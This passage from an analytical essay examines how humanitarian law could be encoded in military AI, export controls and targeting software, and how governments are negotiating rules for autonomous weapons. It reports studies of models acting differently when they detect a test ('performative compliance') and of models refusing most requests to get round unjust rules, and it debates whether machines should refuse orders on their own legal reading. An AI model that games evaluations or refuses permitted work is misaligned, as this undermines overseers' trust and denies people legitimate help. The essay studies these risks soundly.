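Eichner (2026) reported in *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens* that by September 2026 Britain had suspended or refused more than 80 licences for arms exports to Israel, but most F-35 parts remained exempt. That month the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, announced a "double lock" against arms that materially contribute to Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. Eight days later the trade department said it had suspended nothing further, largely because existing suspensions already covered such items, according to Common Dreams' *UK's New Israel Sanctions Haven't Actually Suspended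 Any Weapons Transfers*.

Licensing records only partly show what companies exported and where it went. According to files described in *Secret UK Arms Files Reveal Wartime Exports and Unanswered Questions Over Israel* (2026), 67 licences associated with Israel's government were active in July 2024, and companies had used 25 of them to export goods since October 2023. Some of the licences covered targeting equipment. But a used licence doesn't show how much a company shipped, and a part sent to the F-35 pool may have ended up in another country's aircraft.

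### Microsoft turns off a customer

A company that supplies a service can stop it without recalling any hardware. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Their sources said the unit had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes.

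On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. He said investigators had looked at Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel.

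Microsoft withdrew seven weeks after the first articles. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings within days of publication, and the paper's sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped storing the data, but the unit very likely kept it.

Microsoft acted on a rule about surveillance, so it didn't have to decide whether any strike was lawful. It also depended on journalists to discover the problem. In May 2025 it had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

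### Few public rules for exported AI

Governments seldom publish the terms of licences or sale agreements, so it is hard to establish whether any of them set legal conditions specifically on military AI. The best-known public declarations are not binding and set no such conditions. States that endorse the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 commit to lawful use, but the declaration sets no conditions for sales. Under an American-led declaration of 2016 on exporting armed drones, suppliers should consider a buyer's record of keeping its international obligations, but this applies to armed drones in general, not specifically to the AI inside them. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 put foreign sales of autonomous weapons through the Pentagon's existing security and disclosure procedures and added no separate legal test.

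Suppliers may not need a special licence to have influence. Many military AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinements from their suppliers during use, according to SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026). When the Dutch government revoked two licences that exporters had already used, it told parliament that the goods had left the country and it no longer had any real control over them. A supplier has much more control over exported software that needs an update every month.

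### Thirty tankers and a cautious supplier

In a hypothetical case, a supplier that rejects war-sustaining targets sells strike drones that can recognise vehicles to a state that accepts such targets. The buyer is fighting an armed group and finds 30 tankers on a road. Twelve are taking diesel to the group's fighters, and 18 are taking crude to smugglers. The crude falls within O'Connor's limits, so the buyer regards all 30 tankers as military objectives. The supplier regards only the 12 carrying diesel as lawful targets.

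A written assurance can state exactly the supplier's rule against attacking objects that only earn money. If the buyer keeps its word and knows what each tanker is carrying, it will spare the 18 that only earn money and attack the other 12. If it breaks its word, the drones will attack all 30, and the supplier may hear about it weeks later.

The supplier could instead lock the category "fuel tanker" before delivery. This protects the 18, but it also protects the 12 that both states consider lawful targets. The HIMARS modification worked because the type of missile loaded is a physical fact, but a camera can't tell which tankers only earn money, as with Islamic State's trucks. The supplier could make the lock open when an operator enters "military fuel", but it would then be close to relying on a promise again.

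| Control | Enforceability | Buyer's sovereignty | Reliability in combat | Incentive to choose another seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written assurance | Weak, unless the supplier can check and later deliveries depend on it | Buyer keeps the decision | Unaffected | Low |
| Locked target category | Strong until the buyer removes the lock | Supplier decides in advance | Predictable, but blocks some lawful attacks | High if the category matters to the buyer |
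| Remote updates | Strong while the drones connect and the buyer installs them | Supplier can change the rules during a war | Worst if an update fails or an enemy hijacks the channel | Very high |
| Withdrawal of service | Strong for cloud services; slow for drones already delivered | Buyer decides until the service stops | Good until the cut-off, then unrelated lawful missions suffer too | High, especially after one supplier has done it |

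Remote updates seem to be the most precise control, because the supplier can leave tankers on the list and remove them only if the buyer starts attacking the crude. But the buyer can avoid updates by keeping its drones offline and going without improvements. An update could also arrive while the drones were defending a city. A later government of the supplier state might adopt the American reading and allow attacks on that category again, so the buyer would be accepting whatever view the supplier held at the time rather than a fixed rule.

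How much these conditions restrain a buyer depends on its alternatives. Ukraine had few in 2022 and accepted launchers it could not fully use, whereas Unit 8200 could turn to other cloud companies. Arms Control Wonk's *Pentagon Blocks Ukraine Strikes* concluded from the 2025 restrictions that allies should build their own targeting capabilities. If the buyer in the example responds to the lock by choosing a less demanding seller, it can attack all 30 tankers, and the first supplier can no longer use updates or spare parts to bargain. Coalition planners can similarly avoid a strict partner by passing the target to a less strict one.

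A mixture of controls would suit this case better than a lock. The buyer could legally commit to sparing the 18 and keep a record of the evidence for each tanker it attacks. The supplier could inspect a sample of these records every few months and make deliveries of spare parts depend on the result. The supplier would discover some violations only after they had happened, and a dishonest buyer could falsify the records, but the drones could still stop fuel from reaching the group's fighters.

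### What a supplier may claim

A supplier doesn't need authority over the buyer to refuse a sale. It is responsible for its own assistance, and nothing obliges it to help with attacks it considers illegal. If it states its conditions before the sale, the buyer can accept them or go elsewhere. A secret modification denies the buyer that choice, and in a war it could lead a commander to make plans that depend on a capability the weapon doesn't have.

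Much of the case against a developer's veto also applies to any wider claim by a supplier state. Neither the supplier nor the buyer is bound by the other's reading of Article 52, and the buyer may also suspect that a legal condition hides a strategic one. A supplier that fears escalation is entitled to limit what it supplies, but it should give that as its reason. The buyer can then negotiate over the policy with the minister who made it, without the lawyers and evidence that a legal disagreement would require.

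The sale agreement could label each limit as legal or strategic, name the document that contains the supplier's reading of humanitarian law, and require notice before anyone changes it. It should also state that unlocking a category is not legal approval.

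## Machines that judge the law for themselves

Manuals, contracts and export locks all set a machine's limits before it encounters a target. A system that can refuse orders could in principle also work out for itself what the law forbids. Some engineers have tried to write the law as logic that a program can check. A newer option is to use language models, which have been trained on legal texts along with many other kinds of text.

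### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked the US Army Research Office to fund the design of a robot that would obey the law of war. He received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. His team built a prototype and tested it on a simulated drone. Its best-known part, the ethical governor, sits between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks, and blocks any attack that breaks a rule.

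The team stored each rule as a "constraint", made up of a logical formula, a plain-English explanation, a note of the rule's origin and an on/off switch. One constraint blocks an attack if the drone has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in a long-term memory and apply to every mission. A short-term memory holds one mission's rules of engagement, which can include obligations to attack as well as prohibitions.

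When the drone proposes a strike, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area".
2. It compares these statements with the prohibitions. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It looks for at least one rule of engagement that requires the attack. If it finds none, the drone holds fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
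4. It searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least civilian harm. If the harm would still be too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

For the last step, the programmers graded military necessity from 1 to 5 and civilian harm from none to high. At level 2 the governor permits low harm but not medium, and at level 5 it permits high harm. The team invented these values for the demonstration.

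In one test the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. The team based the scene on a 2006 incident in which the American military decided not to bomb a Taliban gathering. In another test the drone found a convoy between a hospital and a block of flats. The governor picked a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in a nearby taxi.

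In both tests, people supplied the reading of the law. They decided that a cemetery is a cultural landmark, how close counts as "close", and that a few deaths in a taxi amount to "low" harm. The team labelled the cemetery rule as law of war, but that label is debatable. Protecting a religious or historic site from attack is different from protecting fighters who gather there. Another lawyer might call the rule a policy, though the governor would enforce it just as firmly.

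### Who may overrule the governor

The prototype also included a "responsibility advisor", which *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes in detail. Before a mission, the operator must read and accept every obligation to attack, one at a time. The operator must also accept any prohibition that has changed since their training, and then type their name to take responsibility.

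One operator can stop the robot from firing, immediately and without giving a reason. If the robot refuses to fire, two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each send a separate coded message to override it. The software first lists each constraint that the attack would violate, and the operator has to tick them off. It then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

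The second key is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the immediate superior may be the person who ordered the attack. The report to lawyers seems more useful, since it goes to people outside that relationship. Arkin and colleagues also thought it might be wise to leave out this kind of override, so that the system could err only by not firing. Not firing would be a safe error if the robot were hunting a lone fighter, but not if it were the only thing defending a camp.

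The design specifies fairly clearly who can change the reading. Changing the long-term memory requires special permission from two people, and the developer who writes a constraint must take responsibility for it. Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility both to those who write rules of engagement for the machine and to those who translate them into code. But the procedure doesn't test whether a new reading is right, so two officers with the correct keys could have entered the American drug-boat opinion as easily as the 2023 presumption of civilian status.

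To test the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user and went through two missions, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This shows that the screens worked, but not that they would make a soldier under fire more careful. There is no sign that the Pentagon adopted the design. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback".

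### A formula with one value missing

Kwik and colleagues, whose hypothetical targeting system combines learned parts with written rules, express proportionality as a ratio. They divide the expected incidental harm (*IH*) by the military advantage (*MA*), and the attack is legal if the result is no higher than a threshold:

*IH / MA* ≤ *p*

They don't give a value for *p*. If an attack scores 4 for harm and 10 for advantage, the ratio is 0.4. The attack is legal if *p* is 0.5 and illegal if *p* is 0.3, so whoever sets *p* decides what "excessive" means.

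The scores also depend on the human annotators, who rate many possible results of attacks by how far each one serves values such as military advantage or civilian life. In the proposal, a program then learns from these ratings to predict the scores of new results. If one team of annotators gave harm scores twice as high as another team's, every ratio would double, and the same threshold *p* would forbid attacks that it allowed under the other team's scores. A state checking an ally's system would therefore need to see the scoring instructions as well as the threshold.

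Their rule for minimising harm selects the option with the lowest ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, which isn't always the one that harms the fewest civilians. Suppose a small bomb scores 2 for harm and 4 for advantage, a ratio of 0.5, while a large bomb scores 6 and 20, a ratio of 0.3. The rule selects the large bomb, which does three times the harm. A commander may sometimes reject a less harmful option because it gives up too much military advantage, but whether this is such a case is a legal judgement, and applying the rule settles it automatically.

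A related conference paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental verification of such a control system. Experiments can confirm that software applies a formula correctly, but they can't establish the right value of *p*. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) leave it to the military to judge whether to give a device these tasks, and hold commanders responsible for knowing how reliable the device is.

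### Language models and the readings they absorb

A large language model learns from text that very probably includes military manuals, ICRC commentaries, law journals and news reports about air strikes. The people who wrote these texts disagree about whether oil trucks and bomb makers may be attacked. The model can answer without anyone having chosen between their views, and no line of code records which view it applied. It may apply the American test when an officer describes a target in the vocabulary of the Pentagon's manual, but the ICRC's test when someone describes the same target in the ICRC's terms.

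Arkin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping opaque machine learning out of the parts that applied the law. One component could adjust the constraints, but only between missions, and the software had to explain the changes to the operator. Developers of language models have less precise tools. They can train the model further or give it written instructions. An instruction to apply the Pentagon's manual would bring back the government's reading, if the model followed it.

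The best-known developers publish principles for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, allows the model to refuse requests as a conscientious objector, even those from Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream models but not every specialised one, so it may not apply to the version for national security customers. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec give the company's own rules the highest authority, followed by instructions from the business that deploys the model and then those from the user. They also prohibit using the models to facilitate war crimes.

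Both documents are clearest about extreme abuses. Neither settles whether a tanker becomes a military objective because it earns money. A model trained on either one would have to get its answer elsewhere, such as from the customer's instructions or the rest of its training data.

### Law-following AI

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design advanced AI agents to obey the law even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that they wanted to prevent "AI henchmen", which would serve their principals whatever the law requires. Human agents already have a duty to obey the law even when an employer tells them to break it. O'Keefe and colleagues would extend such duties to AI agents without giving them the rights of legal persons. For high-risk uses, especially in government, they favour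 requiring proof of compliance before deployment.

They also argue that law is a more legitimate standard than values chosen by developers, because it comes from a public political process. The argument is strong where the law is settled. For example, an AI agent that refuses to falsify a tax return is following a rule that a legislature passed, not its developer's values. Hernandez Delgado objects that laws can conflict between jurisdictions and can reflect the biases of dominant groups. She also thinks the proposal gives too little guidance on whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Following the letter lets an agent exploit loopholes, but interpreting the spirit requires the kind of value judgement that the proposal was meant to avoid.

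Humanitarian law raises both problems at once, because allies can have different treaty obligations and "effective contribution" has no precise literal meaning.

A government's own legal opinions are even harder to handle. Suppose a law-following agent had been asked to help sink a drug boat the day after the Justice Department signed its opinion in September 2025. If "the law" includes any opinion that binds government staff, the agent would help, and its duty to refuse would add nothing to ordinary obedience. If "the law" means the agent's best prediction of what a court would decide, the agent might well refuse, but courts seldom rule on targeting, so the prediction would rest on little evidence. A third version would let the agent treat the opinion as one argument among several, as an independent lawyer would, though officers acting for the government don't have that freedom.

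Hernandez Delgado raises a more basic technical objection, that an agent may appear lawful only while it is being tested. She calls this "performative compliance" and cites experiments in which capable models behaved differently when they detected a test. She recommends special benchmarks and continued monitoring. If she is right, choosing the right reading of the law would not guarantee that a deployed model followed it.

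### What the tests show

In 2025 Mavi and colleagues gave eight leading language models 322 prompts about explicit violations of humanitarian law. Most of the models refused, although technical language and requests for computer code exposed weaknesses. The test is useful because a military assistant that helped to plan a massacre would be dangerous under anybody's reading of the law. But each prompt has an agreed answer, so a model's refusal to help kill prisoners doesn't show how it would answer a disputed question, such as the one about oil revenue.

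*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models as planners. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for countries in 90 simulated multi-turn crises across three regions. Drinkall counted how often the models chose civilian targets and, separately, dual-use targets, and measured how many simulated civilian casualties they tolerated.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate at which models breached the rule of distinction | 16.7% to 66.7% |
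| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 for Gemini 2.5; 3.47 for Llama 3.1 |
| Mean simulated civilian casualty value | 17.6 for Gemini 2.5; 28.4 for Llama 3.1 |
| Change in that value during a crisis | From 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late turns |

Llama 3.1 chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A defence ministry could therefore change how its planning software treats civilians by switching suppliers, even if no lawyer changed a rule. The harm that models accepted also rose during a crisis, so a short test before deployment could underestimate what a model will accept later.

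The study doesn't show that Llama 3.1 interpreted the law differently from Gemini 2.5. Llama may have lost track of the rules or put more weight on winning. Drinkall also used ordinary commercial models and doesn't claim to predict how military versions would behave. Newer models have since superseded all three, as well as the generation that Mavi and colleagues tested. Neither study appears to have been publicly replicated on 2026 models.

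*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, April 2026) tested newer models, but on rules in general rather than humanitarian law. The study used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception. Across 18 configurations from seven model families, the models declined to help with 75.4% of these requests. They discussed the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but usually declined anyway.

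Only 47 of the 1,290 cases involved military command, and another language model graded the answers, so the result provides little direct evidence about war. But it suggests that refusal is a poor sign of legal judgement. A model might refuse an unlawful strike because the request mentions killing, without applying Article 52. Refusal could even support an unlawful order. If a soldier asked how to avoid obeying a command to shoot prisoners, a model that refuses to help people break rules might not help.

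A better test for disputed law would present the same target many times, varying the wording and irrelevant details. If a model approved an attack on the same oil convoy 60 times out of 100, a commander would learn that the model was inconsistent, but not whether the convoy was a lawful target. Where the answers were consistent, testers could compare them with the published readings to see whose reading they matched.

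### Soldiers can refuse, so why not machines?

Governments can fail to restrain themselves, as the secret American legal opinions on interrogation and drug boats showed. Officials could not use the threat of dismissal or the promise of promotion to sway a machine that formed its own view of the law. If thousands of drones ran the same model and one refused to take part in a massacre, the leader who ordered it could not find a more willing drone among the rest.

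Arkin and colleagues ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They point out that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders. Under the doctrine they cite, a soldier who carried out an unlawful order has a defence unless the soldier knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

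That standard supports letting a machine refuse some orders, but not letting it decide every legal question for itself. Anyone of ordinary sense would know that shooting shipwrecked sailors is illegal, and a machine should refuse to do it. Specialists have disagreed for decades about whether a tanker that earns money for an enemy is a lawful target. A private who refused to attack one because they found the ICRC's reasoning more persuasive would probably face a court martial, so the comparison with a soldier doesn't justify giving a machine more freedom.

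A machine also has no standing to settle a dispute between states. Even the ICRC accepts that its guidance doesn't bind governments, so it would be strange to give more authority to a model whose developer never consulted any government about what Article 52 means.

Commanders would have practical complaints as well. They can plan around a manual, but not around a model that may change its answer when a staff officer rewords the request. A model's mistake would also spread further than a soldier's. If one soldier wrongly refuses to fire on an approaching tank, others can still stop it, but every copy of the model might refuse at once.

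The model may also be less independent than it appears. Its developers selected the training texts, wrote the principles and rewarded some answers over others. They could push the model towards a narrow or a generous reading of the law without describing this as a legal decision, and perhaps without noticing. An officer would see the model's answer as a neutral ruling, although it might reflect the opinions of a few dozen staff at one company.

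Independent judgement could also make it easier to avoid blame. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) insist that the duty to comply falls on states and commanders, who can't outsource it to technology. They think models that can't explain their reasoning are poorly suited to military decisions. If a model approved a strike that turned out to be unlawful, a commander would be tempted to defend the decision by citing the model's approval, and the model can't be put on trial.

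The ICRC holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine, but this rule is hard to apply to weapons that search for their own targets. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that verifying a target involves both establishing facts and classifying the target legally, and that the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object under attack. Users of such a weapon can't finish verifying its targets before launch because they don't yet know which ones it will find. They can choose the category "enemy tank" in advance, but the weapon must still determine whether a particular vehicle belongs in it. That is close to a question of fact for tanks, but identifying a "civilian directly participating in hostilities" would require the machine to apply a good deal of law.

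The arguments for independence are therefore strongest for flagrant crimes and weakest for disputed targets. A designer could use that difference.

### One mast, three designs

In the television mast example, the enemy's mast carries propaganda but no military traffic, and a strike on it would probably kill four civilian technicians. The attacking state's manual treats the mast as a military objective, while the manuals of two allies treat it as civilian. The commander considers four deaths proportionate.

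A machine could defer fully to its own government's reading of the law or decide entirely for itself. A common-core design instead applies every serious reading and refuses an attack only if it is unlawful under all of them. If the readings give different answers, the machine sends the case to a named person, who must record a decision and the reasons for it. This design extends the idea of using the ICRC's guidance to check a government's own manual.

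| Request | Full deference | Full independence | Common core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the mast | Allow | Depends on the model, and perhaps on the wording | Refer to the named person |
| Shoot the wounded technicians afterwards | Refuse, unless a government opinion permits it | Very probably refuse | Refuse |
| Aim at the technicians, after a new government opinion calls broadcasting direct participation | Allow | Depends on the model | Refuse, or refer if the opinion counts as serious |
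| Strike a mast that staff have wrongly recorded as carrying military orders | Allow | Allow, unless the model finds the error | Allow |

An advantage of the common core is that a government can't make the machine shoot the wounded merely by rewriting its own manual. It also leaves open whether propaganda contributes to military action, and it keeps the named person answerable for the strike on the mast, as Assaad and Dorsey would require. But someone has to decide which readings are serious.

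If every signed government opinion counts, a single memorandum can change a refusal into a referral, as the third row shows. The designers could accept only published readings. That would have excluded the secret opinion on drug boats, but a government could meet the condition by publishing its opinion. They could instead require support from several states, but that might exclude the United States' long-standing view of war-sustaining objects from its own system, and it would be unlikely to buy a system built that way.

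### What the common core fails to catch

All three designs can fail in the last row of the table for the same reason. A mast carrying military orders is a lawful target under all the readings, so their agreement does not protect against a false record. The common core would have allowed the Minab strike if it had relied on the outdated target data, and it would have allowed the Hawija strike based on the estimate the Dutch received.

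The system would also seldom refuse an attack as disproportionate. Experts disagree so widely about how many civilian deaths are acceptable that, if the system includes a range of their views, the expected harm will usually be acceptable under at least one of them. Nearly every hard case will then go to the named person.

The way the software combines the readings can also let through a strike that each of them forbids. Suppose the system contains only two readings, and destroying the mast would kill four people directly and lead to 30 later deaths by silencing emergency warnings. Under the first reading, the mast is a lawful target, but all 34 deaths count and are excessive. Under the second, only the four direct deaths count and they are not excessive, but the mast is civilian. If the software takes the first reading's answer on the target and the second's on the deaths, it will allow the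 strike.

| Test | First reading | Second reading | Does any reading object? | Do all readings object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mast a military objective? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Are the civilian deaths acceptable? | No, 34 is too many | Yes, 4 is tolerable | Yes | No |
| Is the whole attack lawful? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Both readings forbid the attack, so the machine should refuse it. But if engineers compare the readings one test at a time, they find a disagreement on each test and no shared objection, so the software refers the strike instead of refusing it. Engineers can avoid this by having the software reach a final answer under each reading before comparing the two.

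The greatest weakness is the reliance on a named person to settle disputed cases. If staff propose 200 strikes in a day and the readings conflict on 60 of them, one lawyer working an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each. The lawyer may also work for the government whose reading is in dispute, under superiors who expect approval. Someone in that position will probably apply the government's manual every time, and the system will then treat disputed targets the same way it would under full deference, except that a lawyer will be named on each approval.

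## Whether encoded rules would change customary law

Software can't rewrite a treaty, so any change that encoded rules made to humanitarian law would come mainly through customary law. A lawyer's decision on whether a mast is a lawful target settles one strike. If machines in dozens of countries applied the same rule to thousands of strikes, the rule might in time bind states that had never agreed to it, or an existing protection might weaken until few governments still treated it as law.

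### Practice and belief

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) is the usual guide to how custom forms. Its 16 conclusions don't bind states, but they restate a method that international courts already used. A customary rule requires a general practice among states, and states must accept that practice as law. Lawyers call this acceptance opinio juris. Anyone who claims that a rule exists has to produce evidence of both the practice and the acceptance.

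Practice includes words as well as acts, so military operations, statutes, court decisions and diplomatic letters all count, and the commission did not rank them. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it needs no minimum duration. Evidence of legal belief can come from public statements, official publications, government legal opinions and votes on resolutions. A practice can be general without this belief. For example, governments nearly everywhere put out a carpet for a visiting president, but nobody thinks international law requires it.

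### When a machine holds fire

If an army's drone attacks a convoy, the state has attacked it, even if software chose the moment. A system's conduct can therefore count as state practice. But a practice becomes general when many states follow it, so even ten thousand identical strikes by one country would show only that country's consistency.

A system's inaction is harder to interpret. The International Law Commission explains in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) that inaction counts as state practice only if the state deliberately refrained from acting. A drone might not attack an oil tanker because the ministry's lawyers excluded tankers, or because its developers had no pictures of tankers to train it on, and the log could look the same in both cases. A lawyer looking for state practice should start with the officials' decision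 to install the rule.

Even long and deliberate restraint may be weak evidence that states believe the law requires it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether half a century without a nuclear attack showed that states believed such attacks were illegal. It found states too divided on the question to draw that conclusion. A targeting system's repeated refusals to strike could likewise have many non-legal explanations, such as concern about bad publicity, a shortage of missiles or an ally's objection.

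A government that bombs a target and defends the bombing as lawful is claiming a legal right. Permissive rules may therefore leave clearer evidence of legal belief than strict ones, as long as the government defends them in public.

### The American objections of 2007

In 2005 the ICRC published a study that listed 161 rules of humanitarian law as customary. The legal adviser to the State Department and the general counsel of the Pentagon disputed its method in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes, 2007). They examined four of the rules in detail and objected that the study relied too heavily on military manuals and other documents, and too little on what forces did in operations. They also thought the ICRC had inferred legal belief from practice instead of looking for separate evidence of it.

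Their argument about manuals is the one most relevant to software. They wrote that states often put guidance in a manual for policy reasons, so its presence there doesn't show that the state feels legally bound by it. Their example was the United States, which had long said that it would apply the rules in its manuals in every armed conflict, including wars against armed groups, without meaning that the law required all of those rules in such wars.

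Henckaerts, who had co-written the ICRC study, replied in the same journal and argued that what states say should count as well as what their forces do. The commission's later conclusions accept official documents as evidence, as the ICRC had done, but require separate proof of practice and belief, as the Americans wanted.

The American objection that manuals may reflect policy rather than law is stronger against code. A manual usually cites a treaty or gives a reason, whereas a casualty threshold may be only the number 5 in a settings file, with nothing to show whether it reflects law or policy. But code largely avoids the complaint that manuals are only words, because a limit applied in every strike is very close to operational practice. An encoded rule could therefore be good evidence of what a state does but poor evidence of what it thinks the law requires.

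### Secret settings and other states' silence

Other states must know about conduct before it can help to form custom. In its commentaries, the International Law Commission doubts that confidential conduct could contribute unless someone reveals it. A list of permitted targets contributes nothing while it stays classified. The drug-boat campaign was only partly secret. Other governments could see the strikes and object to the killings, but they had only press accounts of the September opinion and would have found it hard to answer its legal theory.

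Silence can count as acceptance if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. If an ally secretly lowers its weapons' confidence threshold from 95% to 75%, other states' silence doesn't count as acceptance, because they don't know about the change. Coalition software could make the setting visible to partners. If a partner's staff can see it on their own screens and the partner says nothing for years, other lawyers have some reason to think it agrees.

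A state can also stay outside a new customary rule by objecting while the rule is forming. It must object clearly, tell other states and keep objecting. Even this doesn't work against the most fundamental rules, from which no state may depart. Switching off a vendor's default in private would not count as an objection. A government that objected in Geneva but kept the default running in its own drones would weaken its case, because inconsistent practice carries less weight.

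### One default in thirty countries

Suppose 30 states buy the same drone, which its manufacturer has set to refuse attacks on oil tankers. The manufacturer's choice isn't state practice, because customary law forms mainly from the conduct of states. Each government that uses the drone may contribute to state practice, but only if it knows about the limit and chooses to keep it.

In this invented case, 6 governments review the default and announce that the law requires it. Another 9 keep it because their commanders distrust the drone's ability to tell tankers apart. The remaining 15 never look at the setting. A careful lawyer would find 15 examples of deliberate restraint, 6 of them based on legal belief, although a salesman could say that all 30 countries follow the rule. Thirty states would also be a small share of the world, and the lawyer would ask whether they included the countries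 that use such drones most.

The company might then reverse the default in an update. If the 15 governments that had never looked at the setting did not notice, their drones would begin attacking tankers, and it would be very hard to argue that those governments had ever held a legal view on the matter. The six that had announced a legal view would have to restore the limit or explain the change.

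### Norms that nobody negotiated

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that people who design, test and operate weapons also create norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate. They think lawyers who look only for formal lawmaking miss much of how norms develop. Bode's later research on air defence is the clearest example. For decades, crews have supervised systems that detect and engage incoming missiles faster than a person can assess them. This practice made a small human role seem normal well before diplomats began to ask how much human control the law requires.

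International lawyers reply that a norm of this kind isn't law, because a navy that leaves its guns in automatic mode doesn't think it has a legal duty to do so and could change the practice at any time. That is correct, but the norm can still have the influence Bode and Huelss describe, because the duty to take "feasible" precautions depends partly on what competent forces ordinarily do. If most forces came to treat a ten-second check as normal, a court might find it adequate even though the text of Article 57 hadn't changed.

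Encoded rules could also affect how treaties are interpreted. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can guide the interpretation of a treaty if it establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning. A default used in 30 countries would fall far short of establishing such agreement for Additional Protocol I unless the other parties clearly accepted it. The air defence example also has limits, since those systems mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, and habits formed in using them may not carry over to attacks on lorries or people.

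### What governments have agreed on paper

States have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), drafted by their expert group, would have banned autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also have required attacks to satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions, without defining them. A system built on the draft would still have needed a government's reading of Article 52.

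One line in the draft went further, calling on states to restrict these weapons "to military objects", an expression that the Protocol doesn't define. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treated the line as a restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. On a looser reading, the line would cover anything that currently counts as a military objective, and so add nothing to existing law. The chair's draft of July 2026 dropped the restriction. The ICRC asked for it to be restored, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

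The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Hours earlier, Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, had recorded a reservation, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey said it would join the consensus, but it denied that the text created obligations or that the parts containing "must" necessarily reflected settled customary law. It added that those parts applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. The reservation was an attempt to stop anyone from later citing the text as proof of Turkey's legal beliefs.

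The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records how delegates described the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia saw no need for restrictions beyond existing law and wanted states to choose their own forms of human control. The United States said that the group still had to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when modified weapons need a new review. According to an article for the Lieber Institute, the report "does little more than reiterate" existing law.

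The United States also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they carry out their legal obligations, and India made a similar suggestion. If governments described their encoded rules in these exchanges, other states could then accept or oppose them. But Turkey had insisted that the text should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

Support for a treaty was wide but not universal. Perrin (2025) reports in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. That October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations.

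Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries at the treaty's review conference in November wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference agreed to two more years of work. Experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed immediate negotiations, said technology was "moving faster than diplomacy", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

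More than 50 states have endorsed the American-led Political Declaration of 2023 on military AI, which imposes no new legal duties. They agreed on measures such as legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch a system off. Each state is to use military AI in line with its own international obligations, which does not change how it reads the law.

| Text | Legal status | Value as evidence of custom |
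|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not binding | Weak, because its measures are expressly good practice |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | Not binding | Votes can show legal belief, but support for talks says little about existing law |
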